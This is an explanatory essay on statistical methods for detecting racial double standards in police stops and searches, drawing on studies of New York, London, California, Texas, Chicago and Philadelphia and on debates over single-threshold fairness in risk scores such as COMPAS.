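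The study covers 2.2 million New York stops from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The odds of a frisk (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people.

The usual next step is to adjust for everything on the form, which reduced the ratio to about 1.2. But this can hide part of an unjustified gap. Suppose officers frisk everyone who makes "furtive movements", tick that box more often for Black people, and rarely find a weapon when they frisk for this reason. Adjusting for furtive movements treats them as a good reason for a frisk, so the gap looks justified. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias.

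They avoid it by adjusting only for risk:

log odds of a frisk = group term + a function of estimated risk

White people are the baseline, with a group term of 0. For another group, a term of 0.7 means odds about twice as high (e^0.7) as for white people with the same estimated risk.

Jung and colleagues fitted the risk model to frisks from 2008 and 2009 and applied it to stops from 2010 and 2011. Among stopped people with the same estimated risk, the odds of being frisked were 2.0 times as high for Black people as for white people, and 1.9 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. When the researchers also adjusted for location, the ratio for Hispanic people fell to 1.6, while the ratio for Black people stayed about the same.

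Officers may notice signs of a weapon that they don't record on the stop form. Jung and colleagues therefore tested how their results would change if a hidden factor could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The gaps between racial groups became less certain, but police still frisked Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to have a weapon.

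These results do not necessarily mean that officers treated people differently because of race. Jung and colleagues ran a simulation in which the chance of a frisk depended on the facts on the form but not directly on race. Risk-adjusted regression still gave odds ratios of 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people, because the simulated officers relied on facts that were related to race but did not predict weapons well. The method was correct to show a disparity, since Black and Hispanic people in the simulation were frisked more often at the same risk. But part of the ratio of 2.0 in the real data could have the same cause, rather than a double standard.

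The results also cast some doubt on whether officers used a threshold. They frisked even the people with the lowest estimated risk more than 40% of the time, and frisked others only somewhat more often as the risk rose. Either officers saw much that the forms leave out, or they did not decide by risk in the way the threshold test assumes.

### Requiring two tests to agree

Johann Gaebler and Goel suggest a much simpler method in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. It combines the benchmark and outcome tests, and indicates a double standard only if officers search one group more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

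If officers search group B more often than group A but succeed less often, they must be using a lower threshold for group B. Suppose they were not. If group B had the lower risk overall, officers would search its members no more often than members of group A. If group B had the higher risk, searches of its members would succeed at least as often. Neither case fits both the higher search rate and the lower success rate.

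The argument requires that, as risk increases, group B's share of the people at each risk level either only rises or only falls. The earlier example of inframarginality violates this condition. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, and 100 members of group A have a 75% chance of carrying a weapon while 200 members of group B have a 50% chance. Everyone else has a 1% chance. Group B's share is then 47% among people with a 1% chance, 100% among those with a 50% chance and zero among those with a 75% chance. With a common threshold of 10%, officers search group B twice as often but find weapons in a smaller share of those searches, so the combined test wrongly indicates a double standard.

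Gaebler and Goel checked this assumption with data on loans, law students, criminal defendants and New York police stops. It roughly held in all four. In simulations based on these data, the combined test almost always identified the right group when it gave a clear result, while the outcome test alone often did not.

The New York data served only to check the assumption. The findings about police come from 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. The test indicated that 33 of the agencies used a lower threshold for searching Black people than for white people, and 32 used a lower threshold for Hispanic people than for white people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

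To apply the combined test to New York's weapon stops, one would need to run it separately in each area, because the published citywide figures combine precincts where officers used very different thresholds. Across the city, officers stopped Black people more often than white people, relative to their numbers in the population, and found weapons in a smaller share of those stops. Even run area by area, the test would show only which group faced the lower threshold, not how much lower it was.

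### What carries over to London?

Research on stops in London more often compares stop rates with population. Luo, McNealis and Li (2025), in *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework*, studied stop and search from January 2019 to December 2023. They focused on "expressive" crimes such as vandalism, public disorder and gang violence, and calculated an index for each of London's 33 boroughs (counting the City of London as one):

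index = (stops of Black people in the borough / Black residents of the borough) / (all stops in London / all residents of London)

If police made 30 stops a year for every 1,000 Black residents of a borough, and 10 for every 1,000 residents of London as a whole, the borough's index would be 3. The index was highest in Richmond upon Thames, Kingston upon Thames and the City of London, and low in boroughs such as Lewisham and Newham. Luo and colleagues conclude that a borough's racial make-up may influence its index.

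The index cannot show a double standard, because it does not measure what the searches found. It may also mislead in places with many visitors. If a borough has 1,000 Black residents and police stop 30 Black people there, 20 of whom live elsewhere, the index counts all 30 stops but only the 1,000 residents. This matters particularly in the City of London, where far more people work than live. Luo and colleagues warn against treating the index as proof that officers discriminated against individuals.

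London's thresholds can't be inferred from New York's, but researchers could use the same tests in London. Its records include each person's ethnicity, what the officer was looking for and the outcome of the search. Researchers could use them to compare hit rates for weapon searches between ethnic groups within each borough, and then try to estimate the threshold for each group.

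## What does one threshold for everyone make equal, and what does it leave unequal?

A police department could end every double standard by using one threshold for everyone and still have large disparities. Officers might stop one group far more often than another, and unarmed members of that group would then be more likely to be stopped. Much of the argument about stop guidelines is over whether the threshold, the stop rate, or the risk to unarmed people should be equal.

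### Four things a department could equalise

Let *r* be a person's estimated chance of carrying a weapon, and *t* the threshold. A department could give every group the same threshold, which means that officers stop a person if r ≥ t, with one *t* for everyone. Or it could aim for the same value of one of these:

search rate = people stopped / people in the group

hit rate = people found with a weapon / people stopped

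innocent-stop rate = unarmed people stopped / unarmed people in the group

"Innocent" here means only that the person has no weapon. Researchers usually call the innocent-stop rate the false positive rate.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members. Group A has 100 people with a 20% chance of carrying a weapon, and group B has 300. Everyone else has a 1% chance. Officers stop everyone whose chance is at least 10%.

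| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 100 | 300 |
| Weapons found | 20 | 60 |
| Search rate | 10% | 30% |
| Hit rate | 20% | 20% |
| Unarmed people stopped | 80 of 971 | 240 of 933 |
| Innocent-stop rate | 8% | 26% |

Defenders of the rule point out that officers need the same evidence to stop a member of either group, and that their stops succeed equally often. Critics answer that an unarmed member of B is three times as likely to be stopped as an unarmed member of A. Both are right about the figures, which are linked:

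innocent-stop rate = search rate × (1 − hit rate) / share of the group who are unarmed

One group is searched three times as often as the other. Because the hit rates are equal and nearly everyone in both groups is unarmed, innocent people in that group are also searched about three times as often as innocent people in the other.

What puts people above the threshold partly determines how troubling this gap is. If it is something they are doing, such as carrying what looks like a knife, an unarmed member of B can mostly avoid a stop by not doing it. If it is mainly where they live, unarmed residents face the higher risk whatever they do.

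The same dispute arose over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) recounts how journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones in Broward County, Florida. The developers replied that a high score was equally accurate for both groups, which is similar to having equal hit rates.

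In the example, the hit rates are equal only because everyone above the threshold has the same 20% chance. A common threshold usually gives different hit rates because of the inframarginality problem described earlier, and forcing them to be equal can have odd results. If 100 of B's 300 suspicious people had a 50% chance instead, B's hit rate would rise to 30%. To bring it back to 20%, officers could stop about 160 more people with a 1% chance, or not stop the 100 people most likely to be armed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the best rule with equal hit rates sometimes selects the least promising members of one group. Equal hit rates therefore seem a poor goal for a stop rule, though unequal ones can be useful evidence of a double standard.

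### Why a single threshold does best on one measure

Goel, who helped devise the New York guideline, also worked on the main mathematical argument for a single threshold. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, make this argument about detaining defendants before trial, but say that it applies to other decisions too. For stops, their measure of benefit would be:

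benefit = weapons found − c × people stopped

Here *c* is the harm of a stop divided by the value of finding a weapon. If finding one weapon is worth the harm of ten stops, *c* is 10%.

Stopping a person whose chance is *r* adds *r* − *c* to the benefit on average. This is positive if *r* is above *c* and negative if it is below, so officers get the most benefit by stopping exactly the people whose chance is above *c*. The calculation does not use the person's group. In the example, with *c* at 10%, the benefit is 80 − 0.1 × 400, or 40. Also stopping a person with a 1% chance would lower it by 0.09, and not stopping a person with a 20% chance would lower it by 0.1.

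Suppose the department also wants equal search rates. If officers must search the same share of each group, they do best by searching the riskiest people in each. The thresholds will then usually differ, because the least risky person searched in group A will usually not have the same risk as the least risky person searched in group B.

Requiring equal innocent-stop rates also gives each group its own threshold. Suppose officers stop 80 people in one group who each have a 1% chance of being armed, and let go 99 who each have a 20% chance. If they stopped the 99 instead, they would stop the same number of unarmed people, about 79, but find about 20 weapons instead of one. So whatever innocent-stop rate the department chooses, officers should start with the people most likely to be armed and work down until they reach that rate, which sets the group's threshold.

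In the example, officers could make the search rates equal and still make 400 stops by stopping 200 people in each group. They would have to stop 100 members of A who each have a 1% chance of carrying a weapon, and not stop 100 members of B who each have a 20% chance. They would find 61 weapons instead of 80, and stop 339 unarmed people instead of 320. Equalising the innocent-stop rates with 400 stops would have nearly the same effect.

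But a department can also equalise the innocent-stop rates by making fewer stops. If officers treated A as before and stopped only 96 of the 300 suspicious people in B, the rate would be 8% in both groups. They would stop 163 fewer unarmed members of B and find about 41 fewer weapons. On the measure above, the benefit would fall from 40 to about 20. Someone who thinks *c* is too low for the harm a stop does might still prefer this policy.

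A single threshold can produce different stop rates even when two groups have the same average risk. Suppose everyone in one group has a 5% chance of carrying a weapon. In another group of 1,000 people, 200 have a 21% chance and 800 have a 1% chance. The average is 5% in both groups, but with a 10% threshold, police would stop nobody in the first group and 200 people in the second.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the risk of violent reoffending for 3,377 defendants in Broward County and asked what would happen if judges detained the riskiest 30%. Judges would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to be arrested for a violent crime, they would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The gap arises partly because Black defendants were more likely to have been arrested before, and an earlier arrest strongly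 predicts another. Some of those earlier arrests may reflect heavier policing.

### Where the argument can fail

The measure of benefit treats every stop as equally harmful, which is probably its weakest assumption. Goel and colleagues write that stops cause resentment in minority communities largely because people experience them as cumulative and racially targeted. A man the police have already stopped ten times this year may well suffer more from the next stop than someone they have never stopped. If the harm to him is twice as great, *c* doubles from 10% to 20%, and so does the right threshold for stopping him.

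Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point. They cite the legal scholar Aziz Huq for the possibility that detaining Black defendants does more social harm, which could justify separate thresholds. Strictly, the mathematics supports stopping a person when the chance of finding a weapon outweighs the harm to that person. This gives one threshold for everyone only if the harm of a stop and the value of finding a weapon are the same for everyone.

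It also matters who benefits. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that detaining a dangerous defendant mostly protects the defendant's own community, since most victims of violent crime know their attacker. If the same is true of weapons, members of B get most of the benefit from the 60 weapons found there, and the threshold that is best for the whole city is also best for B. But their neighbours' safety does not compensate the 240 unarmed people whom officers stop, so the benefit to B as a whole does not settle whether those people have a fair complaint.

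Later work from the same school puts even more weight on consequences. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) considers screening for diabetes, where doctors would ideally test everyone with at least a 1.5% chance of having the disease. That threshold covers 76% of white patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. Testing 85% of every group instead would harm members of each one, because doctors would test some white patients who didn't need it and miss some patients in the other groups who did.

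This argument is convincing for screening but less so for stops. A patient who takes the test bears the burden of it and may also benefit. An unarmed person gains nothing from being stopped, so if officers stopped fewer members of B, the unarmed members would be better off. The people worse off would be those whom the missed weapons might hurt.

Another objection to a single threshold is that it may not minimise crime. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) models people who decide whether to commit a crime partly according to how the authorities will treat them. In this model, the rule that minimises crime has equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, which requires different thresholds on the chance of guilt for different groups.

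Suppose, for example, that in both groups, half of the people with a weapon and a tenth of those without one have a visible bulge. In one group 2% of people carry a weapon, so someone with a bulge has about a 9% chance of being armed. In the other, 5% carry a weapon, so the chance is about 21%. With a 10% threshold, officers stop people with bulges only in the second group, so a member of the first group can carry a weapon without risking a stop. If officers instead stop everyone with a bulge, carrying a weapon raises a person's chance of a stop from 10% to 50% in both groups.

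This gives critics of the single threshold an argument based on crime reduction as well as fairness. But it depends on the assumptions that the signs are equally informative in both groups and that people know how officers behave. It also relies on deterrence, which Goel and colleagues insist cannot justify a stop without specific suspicion of the person.

### The threshold is only as fair as the estimate

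A single threshold may not hold everyone to the same standard, because it applies to estimates, which depend on what the designer includes. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) makes this point about what it calls "single-threshold fairness", and gives it as a reason for tests of fairness that don't take the score for granted.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how an official could discriminate while applying one threshold to everyone. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend. A dishonest official uses arrest records to sort Black defendants into those with a 10%, 20% or 40% chance of reoffending, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all a 20% chance. The official then detains everyone whose estimated chance is above 30%. The estimates are calibrated, but the official detains only Black defendants.

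Carelessness can have the same effect. If the items on a stop form distinguish well between white people but poorly between Black people, a department may stop many unarmed Black people who look alike on the form. An auditor therefore needs to check how the designers built the score, as well as its calibration and threshold.

Better information can also reduce how often innocent people are stopped, without separate thresholds for each group. Suppose a new item on the form showed that, of the 300 suspicious people in B, 100 had a 50% chance of carrying a weapon and the other 200 had only a 5% chance. Officers would then stop 100 people in B instead of 300, and find 50 weapons instead of 60. If the item worked equally well in A, the share of innocent people stopped would fall from 8% to about 2% in A and from 26% to about 5% in B. An unarmed member of B would still be about three times as likely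 to be stopped as an unarmed member of A.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest two other remedies, raising the threshold for everyone and making mistakes less harmful. For example, an unsure officer might ask a question that the person is free to ignore, rather than holding them.

### The same bulge in two precincts

The New York score applies one citywide threshold, *T*, and uses area thresholds to convert it into points. As a result, it requires the most points in high-crime, mostly minority precincts.

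Suppose the threshold *T* is −2.2, which corresponds to about a 10% chance of finding a weapon. Officers in two precincts each consider stopping a man with a suspicious bulge, which adds one point to his total. If the precinct and location terms add up to −4.5 in the first precinct, his total is −3.5, or about a 3% chance. If they add up to −2.5 in the second, the total is −1.5, or about 18%. Officers can stop only the second man. They apply the same 10% threshold to both men, but treat them differently for the same behavior.

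Whether this is fair depends on why a bulge is weaker evidence in the first precinct. Goel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that officers there are quicker to call something suspicious. In that case the first man probably had a slight bulge and the second an obvious one, but officers ticked the same box for both. A higher threshold in the first precinct then corrects for the officers' habits.

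The other explanation is that the same sign really is a weaker clue in that precinct. Then two men who behaved identically are treated differently because of where they were standing, and the man who is stopped can reasonably object that he cannot help how many other people with bulges nearby turned out to be armed. A defender of the single threshold could answer that he would gain nothing if police stopped the other man too, and that the extra stop would very likely find nothing.

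One could also argue for lower thresholds in high-crime areas. If a weapon is more likely to be used there, finding it is worth more, and *c* is smaller. The NYPD may have reasoned similarly, since its officers seemed to stop people of every race on less evidence in such places. But lower thresholds would mean more fruitless stops for the people who already face the most. In their article on police discrimination, Goel and colleagues argue that if the department had a policy of requiring different levels of suspicion in different neighbourhoods, it should have explained and justified that policy. A guideline that sets different thresholds should also be explained and justified.

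Another weakness of the area thresholds is that they don't prevent any stops where the threshold is zero, as in much of lower Manhattan. Yet Goel and colleagues found that in nearly every part of the city, officers stopped Black people on less evidence than they did white people. The rule would therefore do nothing for a Black man whom officers stop on weak grounds in an area with a zero threshold.

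A uniform citywide score would avoid some of these complaints, because two people with the same items on the form would get the same decision anywhere in New York. But it performs considerably worse, so officers would have to stop more unarmed people to find the same number of weapons. Many of the extra stops would probably be in precincts where these signs rarely lead to a weapon, the ones the area thresholds protect. The area version therefore seems fairer overall, provided the department explains it publicly and gives officers in zero-threshold areas some minimum to meet.

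### Leaving out race

The full New York model uses the person's race, but the short score does not. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that leaving out traits such as race can harm the people the omission was meant to protect.

In Broward County, women with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who used the same cutoff score for both sexes would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

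Something similar could happen in New York. Among people whom officers stopped there in the same recorded circumstances, white people were about 50% more likely than Black people to have a weapon. A model without race averages over the two groups, so its estimates are too high for Black people and too low for white people. In the earlier example, officers stop Black men for slight bulges and white men only for obvious ones. A rule that used race would drop the stops of the Black men, which a rule that ignored race would allow.

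This may partly explain why Black people made up a smaller share of the top tenth of stops under the full model than under the short score. The two also differ in thousands of other terms, so one can't tell how much of the gap is due to race.

But the case for including race is weaker than this example suggests. In New York the correction would help Black people, but in another city the records might show that Black people were more likely to be armed in the same recorded circumstances. Anyone who includes race only because it improves accuracy would then have to accept a rule that stops Black people on less evidence. The New York correction also depends on the officers' double standard. If officers began to treat everyone alike, the model would keep lowering its estimates for Black people until someone refitted it.

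Including race does not always improve a model's predictions. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added it to their Broward County model, the model performed no better, so they could leave it out. A police department could run the same check on its own model. Even if race did improve the predictions, using it would raise serious legal problems in the United States.

Leaving out the race field does not remove race from a score, because other items, called proxies, may stand in for it. In New York the obvious proxy is the precinct, since neighbourhoods differ so much in their racial make-up. Lenders once used neighbourhood in this way to refuse loans to creditworthy people in minority areas, a practice known as redlining. But Jung and colleagues note that a postcode can also carry legitimate information, and Corbett-Davies and Goel think it is hard to say what counts as a proxy, since almost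 everything useful for prediction is related to race to some extent.

It seems more useful to ask what effect a proxy has. Redlining banks used neighbourhood to treat residents of minority areas worse, while the New York score uses precinct to require stronger evidence before officers stop them. The "suspicious object" may be a more worrying proxy. If an officer's view of whether an object is suspicious depends on who is carrying it, race enters the score through that judgement, even when the race field is removed.

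### Judging people by others like them

Some people object to any rule that judges a person by what other people did. Corbett-Davies and colleagues quote Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, who said that "equal justice can only mean individualized justice", with criminal sentences that fit what each defendant did. On this view, the police should not stop a man with a bulge in his jacket on the grounds that other men with bulges had knives.

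The legal scholars Harcourt and Meares (2011), in *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, reply that nearly all police suspicion is based on traits that describe a group, such as being young or male, running away, or having a bulge in a pocket. In the first quarter of 2009, New York officers gave "furtive movements" as a reason for 81,692 stops, and a match to a suspect's description for only 23,053. Even McFadden suspected Terry because he had learned to associate pacing and looking into windows with robbery.

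Harcourt and Meares seem right that a score does not introduce group statistics into policing, because an officer's experience is also a record of other people, though nobody can inspect it. Holder was also talking about punishment, which ought to depend on what a person has done, whereas a stop is a way to find out what they have done. But Harcourt and Meares put very different groups together, since people can choose whether to run from the police but not how old they are. A score that relies on conduct is easier to defend to an innocent person than one that relies on age or address, even if both predict equally well.

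Harcourt and Meares's own proposal has two steps. Courts would first set a minimum chance of wrongdoing for a stop, as a number instead of a vague standard. Police would then choose at random among the people who met it, much as officers at a checkpoint might stop every tenth car. Random choice would leave officers no room to favour one race over another, and the people they arrested would reflect the mix of offenders in the pool. If a programme of stops turned out to be based on too little suspicion, the people stopped would receive compensation, on the model of payments for injuries at work. Harcourt and Meares leave the choice of minimum to the Supreme Court "in dialogue with the American people".

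In the example of groups A and B, 400 people each have a 20% chance of carrying a weapon. If officers had time for only 200 stops and drew names at random from those 400, they would stop about 50 people in A and 150 in B. Each of the 400 would have the same chance of being stopped, which officers using their own judgement could not guarantee. But the innocent-stop rates would be about 4% in A and 13% in B, so an unarmed member of B would still be about three times as likely to be stopped as one of A.

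Only choosing people at random from the whole population would remove that gap. If officers stopped 400 of the 2,000 people at random, they would stop 20% of each group, innocent or not, and find about 19 weapons instead of 80. Harcourt and Meares do not propose this, because they want every stop to meet a minimum level of suspicion.

Goel and colleagues think that estimating each stop's chance of success could protect people from discrimination as well as random stops would, while making stops more effective. This may be too optimistic about the New York guideline, which only filters stops and can't make officers stop the white people they ignore. The choice of whom to stop could therefore be biased even if every stop met the threshold. A random draw would prevent that bias.

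It is hard to assemble the pool of people from which an officer would choose at random. At a checkpoint, every car passes the officer, so he can easily choose every tenth one. On a busy street, nobody has a list of the people with suspicious bulges, and an officer can't draw lots among people he hasn't noticed. If he draws only among those he has noticed, the pool still depends on who caught his eye.

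## What is lost when police make fewer or more equal searches?

In the example of groups A and B, giving both groups the same search rate cut the number of weapons found from 80 to 61. Real police departments may also leave more guns and drugs on the street if they search fewer people or move searches from one group to another, and people may feel safer carrying them. LELDF's *More Policing, Less Murder* (2025), a report by an American group that defends police officers, blames a decline in arrests and stops for worsening violent crime. It also links more policing to fewer murders in 15 large cities. But police also patrol and investigate, so a link between policing and murder doesn't show what stops contribute.

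### Average and marginal searches

The loss from making fewer searches depends on which ones officers drop. They would first drop marginal searches, the ones they only just decide to make. These searches can have a hit rate well below the average, which is the inframarginality problem described earlier.

Suppose officers make 100 searches. In 20 of them the evidence is strong, and officers find a weapon in half of these. In the other 80 the evidence is weak, and they find one in 5%. They find 14 weapons in total, so the average hit rate is 14%. If they drop ten of the weak searches, they lose about half a weapon, not the 1.4 you would expect from the average hit rate.

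The same is true when officers move a few searches from group A to group B:

change in finds = searches moved × (marginal hit rate in B − marginal hit rate in A)

If marginal searches succeed 5% of the time in A and 2% of the time in B, moving 100 of them from A to B loses about three finds, regardless of the average success rates in A and B.

Economists usually assume that officers search the most suspicious people first, so each further search is less likely to succeed. If officers also apply the same threshold to everyone, equalising search rates usually means they find less, as in the fall from 80 weapons to 61.

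Police records give the average hit rate but don't show which searches were marginal. To estimate the marginal rate, researchers need to see what happens when officers search more or fewer people of the same kind.

### Texas highway troopers

In *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, Feigenberg and Miller (2021) found such a comparison in records of 5 million speeding stops by the Texas Highway Patrol from 2009 to 2015. Troopers searched 2.2% of the Black drivers, 1.2% of the Hispanic drivers and 0.8% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 33% of the searches of Black drivers, 25% of those of Hispanic drivers and 37% of those of white drivers. About half of the finds were drugs and fewer than 4% were weapons. Most of the rest were items such as drug paraphernalia and open containers of alcohol.

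The study uses speeding stops because troopers make them mainly for the speeding itself, which leaves less room to pick out certain kinds of driver. Two people who speed on the same road on weekday evenings may meet different troopers, depending on the shift schedule and where each patrol car is. Feigenberg and Miller argue that, within one patrol area and time of the week, which trooper a driver meets is as good as random.

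The researchers used drivers' criminal records to check whether troopers who searched more often were stopping different kinds of drivers. Troopers were 5.6 percentage points more likely to search a driver with two or more drug arrests than a similar driver with none. But the troopers who stopped drivers with those arrests had usual search rates only 0.03 percentage points higher than the troopers who stopped similar drivers with none. The troopers who searched most were therefore stopping much the same drivers as other troopers.

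The median trooper searched 0.7% of drivers, while one in ten troopers searched at least 3.4%. Troopers who searched more had about the same hit rate. Every 100 extra searches led to about 33 extra finds of contraband, close to the average of 31 finds per 100 searches. If these troopers were searching people whom their colleagues considered less suspicious, their hit rate should have been lower.

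Feigenberg and Miller conclude that troopers can recognise a broad group of drivers worth searching but can't tell who within that group is more likely to be carrying contraband. Troopers who searched often chose similar kinds of people to those who searched rarely.

Two other comparisons gave similar results. When different troopers stopped the same driver on different occasions, 100 extra searches led to about 30 extra finds. On highways that cross from one patrol area into another, where the troopers change abruptly, the figure was 33 or 34.

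These comparisons don't quite show what would happen if one trooper changed his habits. If the troopers with the best judgement also search the most, their skill could keep their hit rates up even though each of them finds less with every further search. To check this, Feigenberg and Miller used the fact that troopers searched more when they worked in areas where other troopers searched more. Comparing the same troopers and the same drivers, they again estimated about 34 finds per 100 extra searches, plus or minus about ten. That fits either a constant hit rate or a modest decline.

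They then estimated what would happen if every trooper searched all three groups at the same rate, with no change in the total number of searches.

| Drivers | Search rate now | Equal search rate | Estimated hit rate now | Estimated hit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.79% | 1.10% | 37.9% | 37.9% |
| Black | 2.22% | 1.10% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.31% | 1.10% | 31.9% | 32.1% |
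| All | 1.10% | 1.10% | 35.1% | 35.9% |

The overall hit rate rises because some searches move to white drivers, whose searches succeed slightly more often. In a million stops, troopers would find contraband about 90 more times, on top of roughly 3,900. This gain is small, and it was not statistically significant in one of the four versions of the calculation, but it matters more that troopers would not find contraband less often.

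The patrol could also narrow the gap by changing where troopers work. Black drivers' search rate was 167% higher than white drivers'. If the patrol sent the troopers who search most readily to the areas with the most white drivers, and those who search least readily to the areas with the most Black and Hispanic drivers, that difference would fall to 56%, and the gap between Hispanic and white drivers would almost disappear. This assumes that troopers would keep their search habits when they moved, as those who worked in several areas mostly did.

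The study's results are much less encouraging about making fewer searches. If the hit rate stays constant, troopers who halve their searches also halve their finds. But in the New York replay, dropping the least promising 42% of stops lost only a tenth of the weapons, partly because a statistical model chose which stops to drop, while the Texas troopers relied on their own judgement. The troopers could have made better use of the information in the Texas records. Feigenberg and Miller estimate that the quarter of troopers who searched most could have cut back to the average search rate and raised their hit rate by about 20% by no longer searching the kinds of drivers on whom searches succeeded least often.

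The results may not apply to stops for weapons on city streets, because they concern drivers whom troopers had already stopped, and very few of the items they found were weapons. Feigenberg and Miller also had no past reform to study, so they could not tell how troopers would react to an order to equalise their searches.

### The sudden fall in stops in 2020

*Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* (Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, 2023) studies two cities where police abruptly made fewer stops. After a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020 and protests spread across the country, officers in Chicago made 44% fewer pedestrian stops and 39% fewer frisks. In Philadelphia, both fell by 74%. Stops had also dropped at the start of the pandemic, but far fewer people were on the streets then, so the study relies mainly on the drop that followed the protests.

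The researchers compared the three weeks before the fall with the six weeks after it, and subtracted the change over the same dates in earlier years. In Chicago, the share of pedestrian frisks that found a gun rose by 2.6 percentage points, from a usual level of about 2.7%. In Philadelphia, it rose by 1.3 points, from about 1.8%. The researchers made eight such comparisons, covering guns and all contraband, on foot and in vehicles, in both cities. Seven of the eight hit rates rose, though only three of the changes were statistically significant.

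Hit rates could also have risen because more people were carrying guns. This is a serious possibility in Chicago, where shootings rose by over 45%. Abrams and colleagues therefore looked at eight police districts where shootings had risen by only about 6%. The gun hit rate for pedestrian frisks still rose by four points there, but the increase was no longer significant because there were so few frisks. Shootings did not rise in Philadelphia, so this explanation is less plausible there.

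Officers can find fewer guns even when their hit rate rises. In Philadelphia, 74% fewer frisks with a hit rate about 70% higher would mean roughly 55% fewer guns found. Abrams and colleagues say the city's results are close to what one would expect if officers frisked people at random. In Chicago, where the gun hit rate nearly doubled, officers may have found about as many guns as before.

The results on race were mixed. Black people's share of stops fell in Philadelphia, which suggests that officers had begun to demand stronger evidence before stopping them. If so, their hit rate should have risen compared with other people's. Among pedestrians, it rose for contraband as a whole but hardly changed for guns, and among people in vehicles it fell.

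Evidence from more places is also mixed. *The George Floyd Effect* reports no consistent improvement in hit rates after the protests, although a larger share of stops ended in an arrest in every place studied. The gap between Black and white stop rates narrowed in all but one place. *Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) covers over 8 million stops in 16 cities between 2019 and 2023. As frisks declined, gun hit rates rose in almost every city, but hit rates for all contraband, which is mostly drugs, barely changed.

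Abrams and Goonetilleke suggest that city officers might be better than highway troopers at choosing whom to search, because an officer on a regular beat gets to know the people there, while a trooper may have only seconds to judge a stranger in a car. If this is right, the Texas results probably understate how many poor searches city police could drop with little loss.

### Do stops discourage people from carrying weapons?

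A hit rate doesn't count people who left a gun at home for fear of a search. If stops discourage many people from carrying weapons, making fewer stops would reduce that deterrent effect as well as the number of weapons officers find. A hit rate could even be low because the policy is working.

Michael Bloomberg, then New York's mayor, used this argument in 2013 to defend the racial disparity in the city's stops. *Stopped by the Police* (Tebes and Fagan, 2022) quotes his warning that stopping people in proportion to census numbers would mean "far more crimes committed against black and Latino New Yorkers".

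They tested the idea by studying what happened after April 2012, when the NYPD began cutting stops in response to the Floyd case. They divided the city into neighbourhoods of about four blocks by four. They used records from 2006 to 2008 to predict how many stops each neighbourhood should have had, given its crime, and compared those with more stops than predicted to those with fewer. In the four years before the cuts, officers made about 93 stops a week per square mile in the heavily stopped group and 51 in the other. Afterwards, stops fell by 44 a week more in the heavily stopped group than in the other.

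Over the next five years, felonies and violent misdemeanours in those neighbourhoods fell by 0.4% compared with the other group. If stops had been deterring crime, crime should have risen more there. The study's margin of error rules out a rise of more than 1.5%.

The result is less certain for shootings, which are much rarer. The estimate is close to zero, but the margin of error includes a rise of about 14%. This uncertainty matters because preventing shootings is a main reason to search for weapons. The comparison would also miss any deterrent effect that was equally strong across the city, though citywide crime stayed fairly flat for a few years after 2012 and then fell slightly. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, an entry in a research centre's catalogue of policing studies, rates the work "moderately rigorous".

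*Simulating Reform* (2026) questions whether New York's stops fell as far as the official figures suggest. Tebes and Fagan cite an audit that found officers had failed to report up to 30% of their stops from 2016 to 2019. Adding back 30% of stops would still leave a fall of about 95% from the 2006–2011 yearly average.

Extra patrols seem to have reduced crime more than stops did. Before 2012, the NYPD regularly chose "Impact Zones" to receive additional officers, and both stops and the number of officers making them rose there by about a third. By the third year, felonies and violent misdemeanours were 8% lower than Tebes and Fagan would have expected without the zones. Since cutting stops alone had no measurable effect, they attribute the drop to the officers' presence. But the zones also got specialised units and stricter enforcement of minor offences, so presence may not be the only cause.

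Results elsewhere vary. In Philadelphia overall crime fell after the protests, while in Chicago violent crime rose by 20%, but too much else was happening that summer to tell whether policing caused either change. Ross's *The Impacts of Philadelphia Traffic Enforcement Reform* describes research on federal investigations of two police departments. In Seattle, police made fewer stops in minority neighbourhoods without harm to public safety. In Cincinnati, where a police shooting had also brought public scrutiny, arrests fell and felonies rose sharply. The Cincinnati result suggests that police cannot always do less without harm, although a fall in arrests is different from ending stops in which police rarely find anything.

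### What fewer stops spare people

Any loss has to be weighed against the harm that stops do. Tebes and Fagan estimate that, before the cuts, officers in New York's higher-crime neighbourhoods made 7.5 stops a year for every Black male resident aged 14 to 18, compared with 2.8 for Hispanic boys and 0.4 for boys of other races.

Tebes and Fagan also estimated that the fall in stops led about 660 fewer students to leave high school early each year. They compared schools whose students lived in heavily stopped neighbourhoods with schools whose students did not. More than 90% of the students who stayed in school as a result were Black or Hispanic. Tebes and Fagan put the benefit to society at over $205 million a year. The size of the effect is uncertain. The chance that a student in the most affected schools left early fell by between 0.36 and 1.66 percentage points a year, depending on the method.

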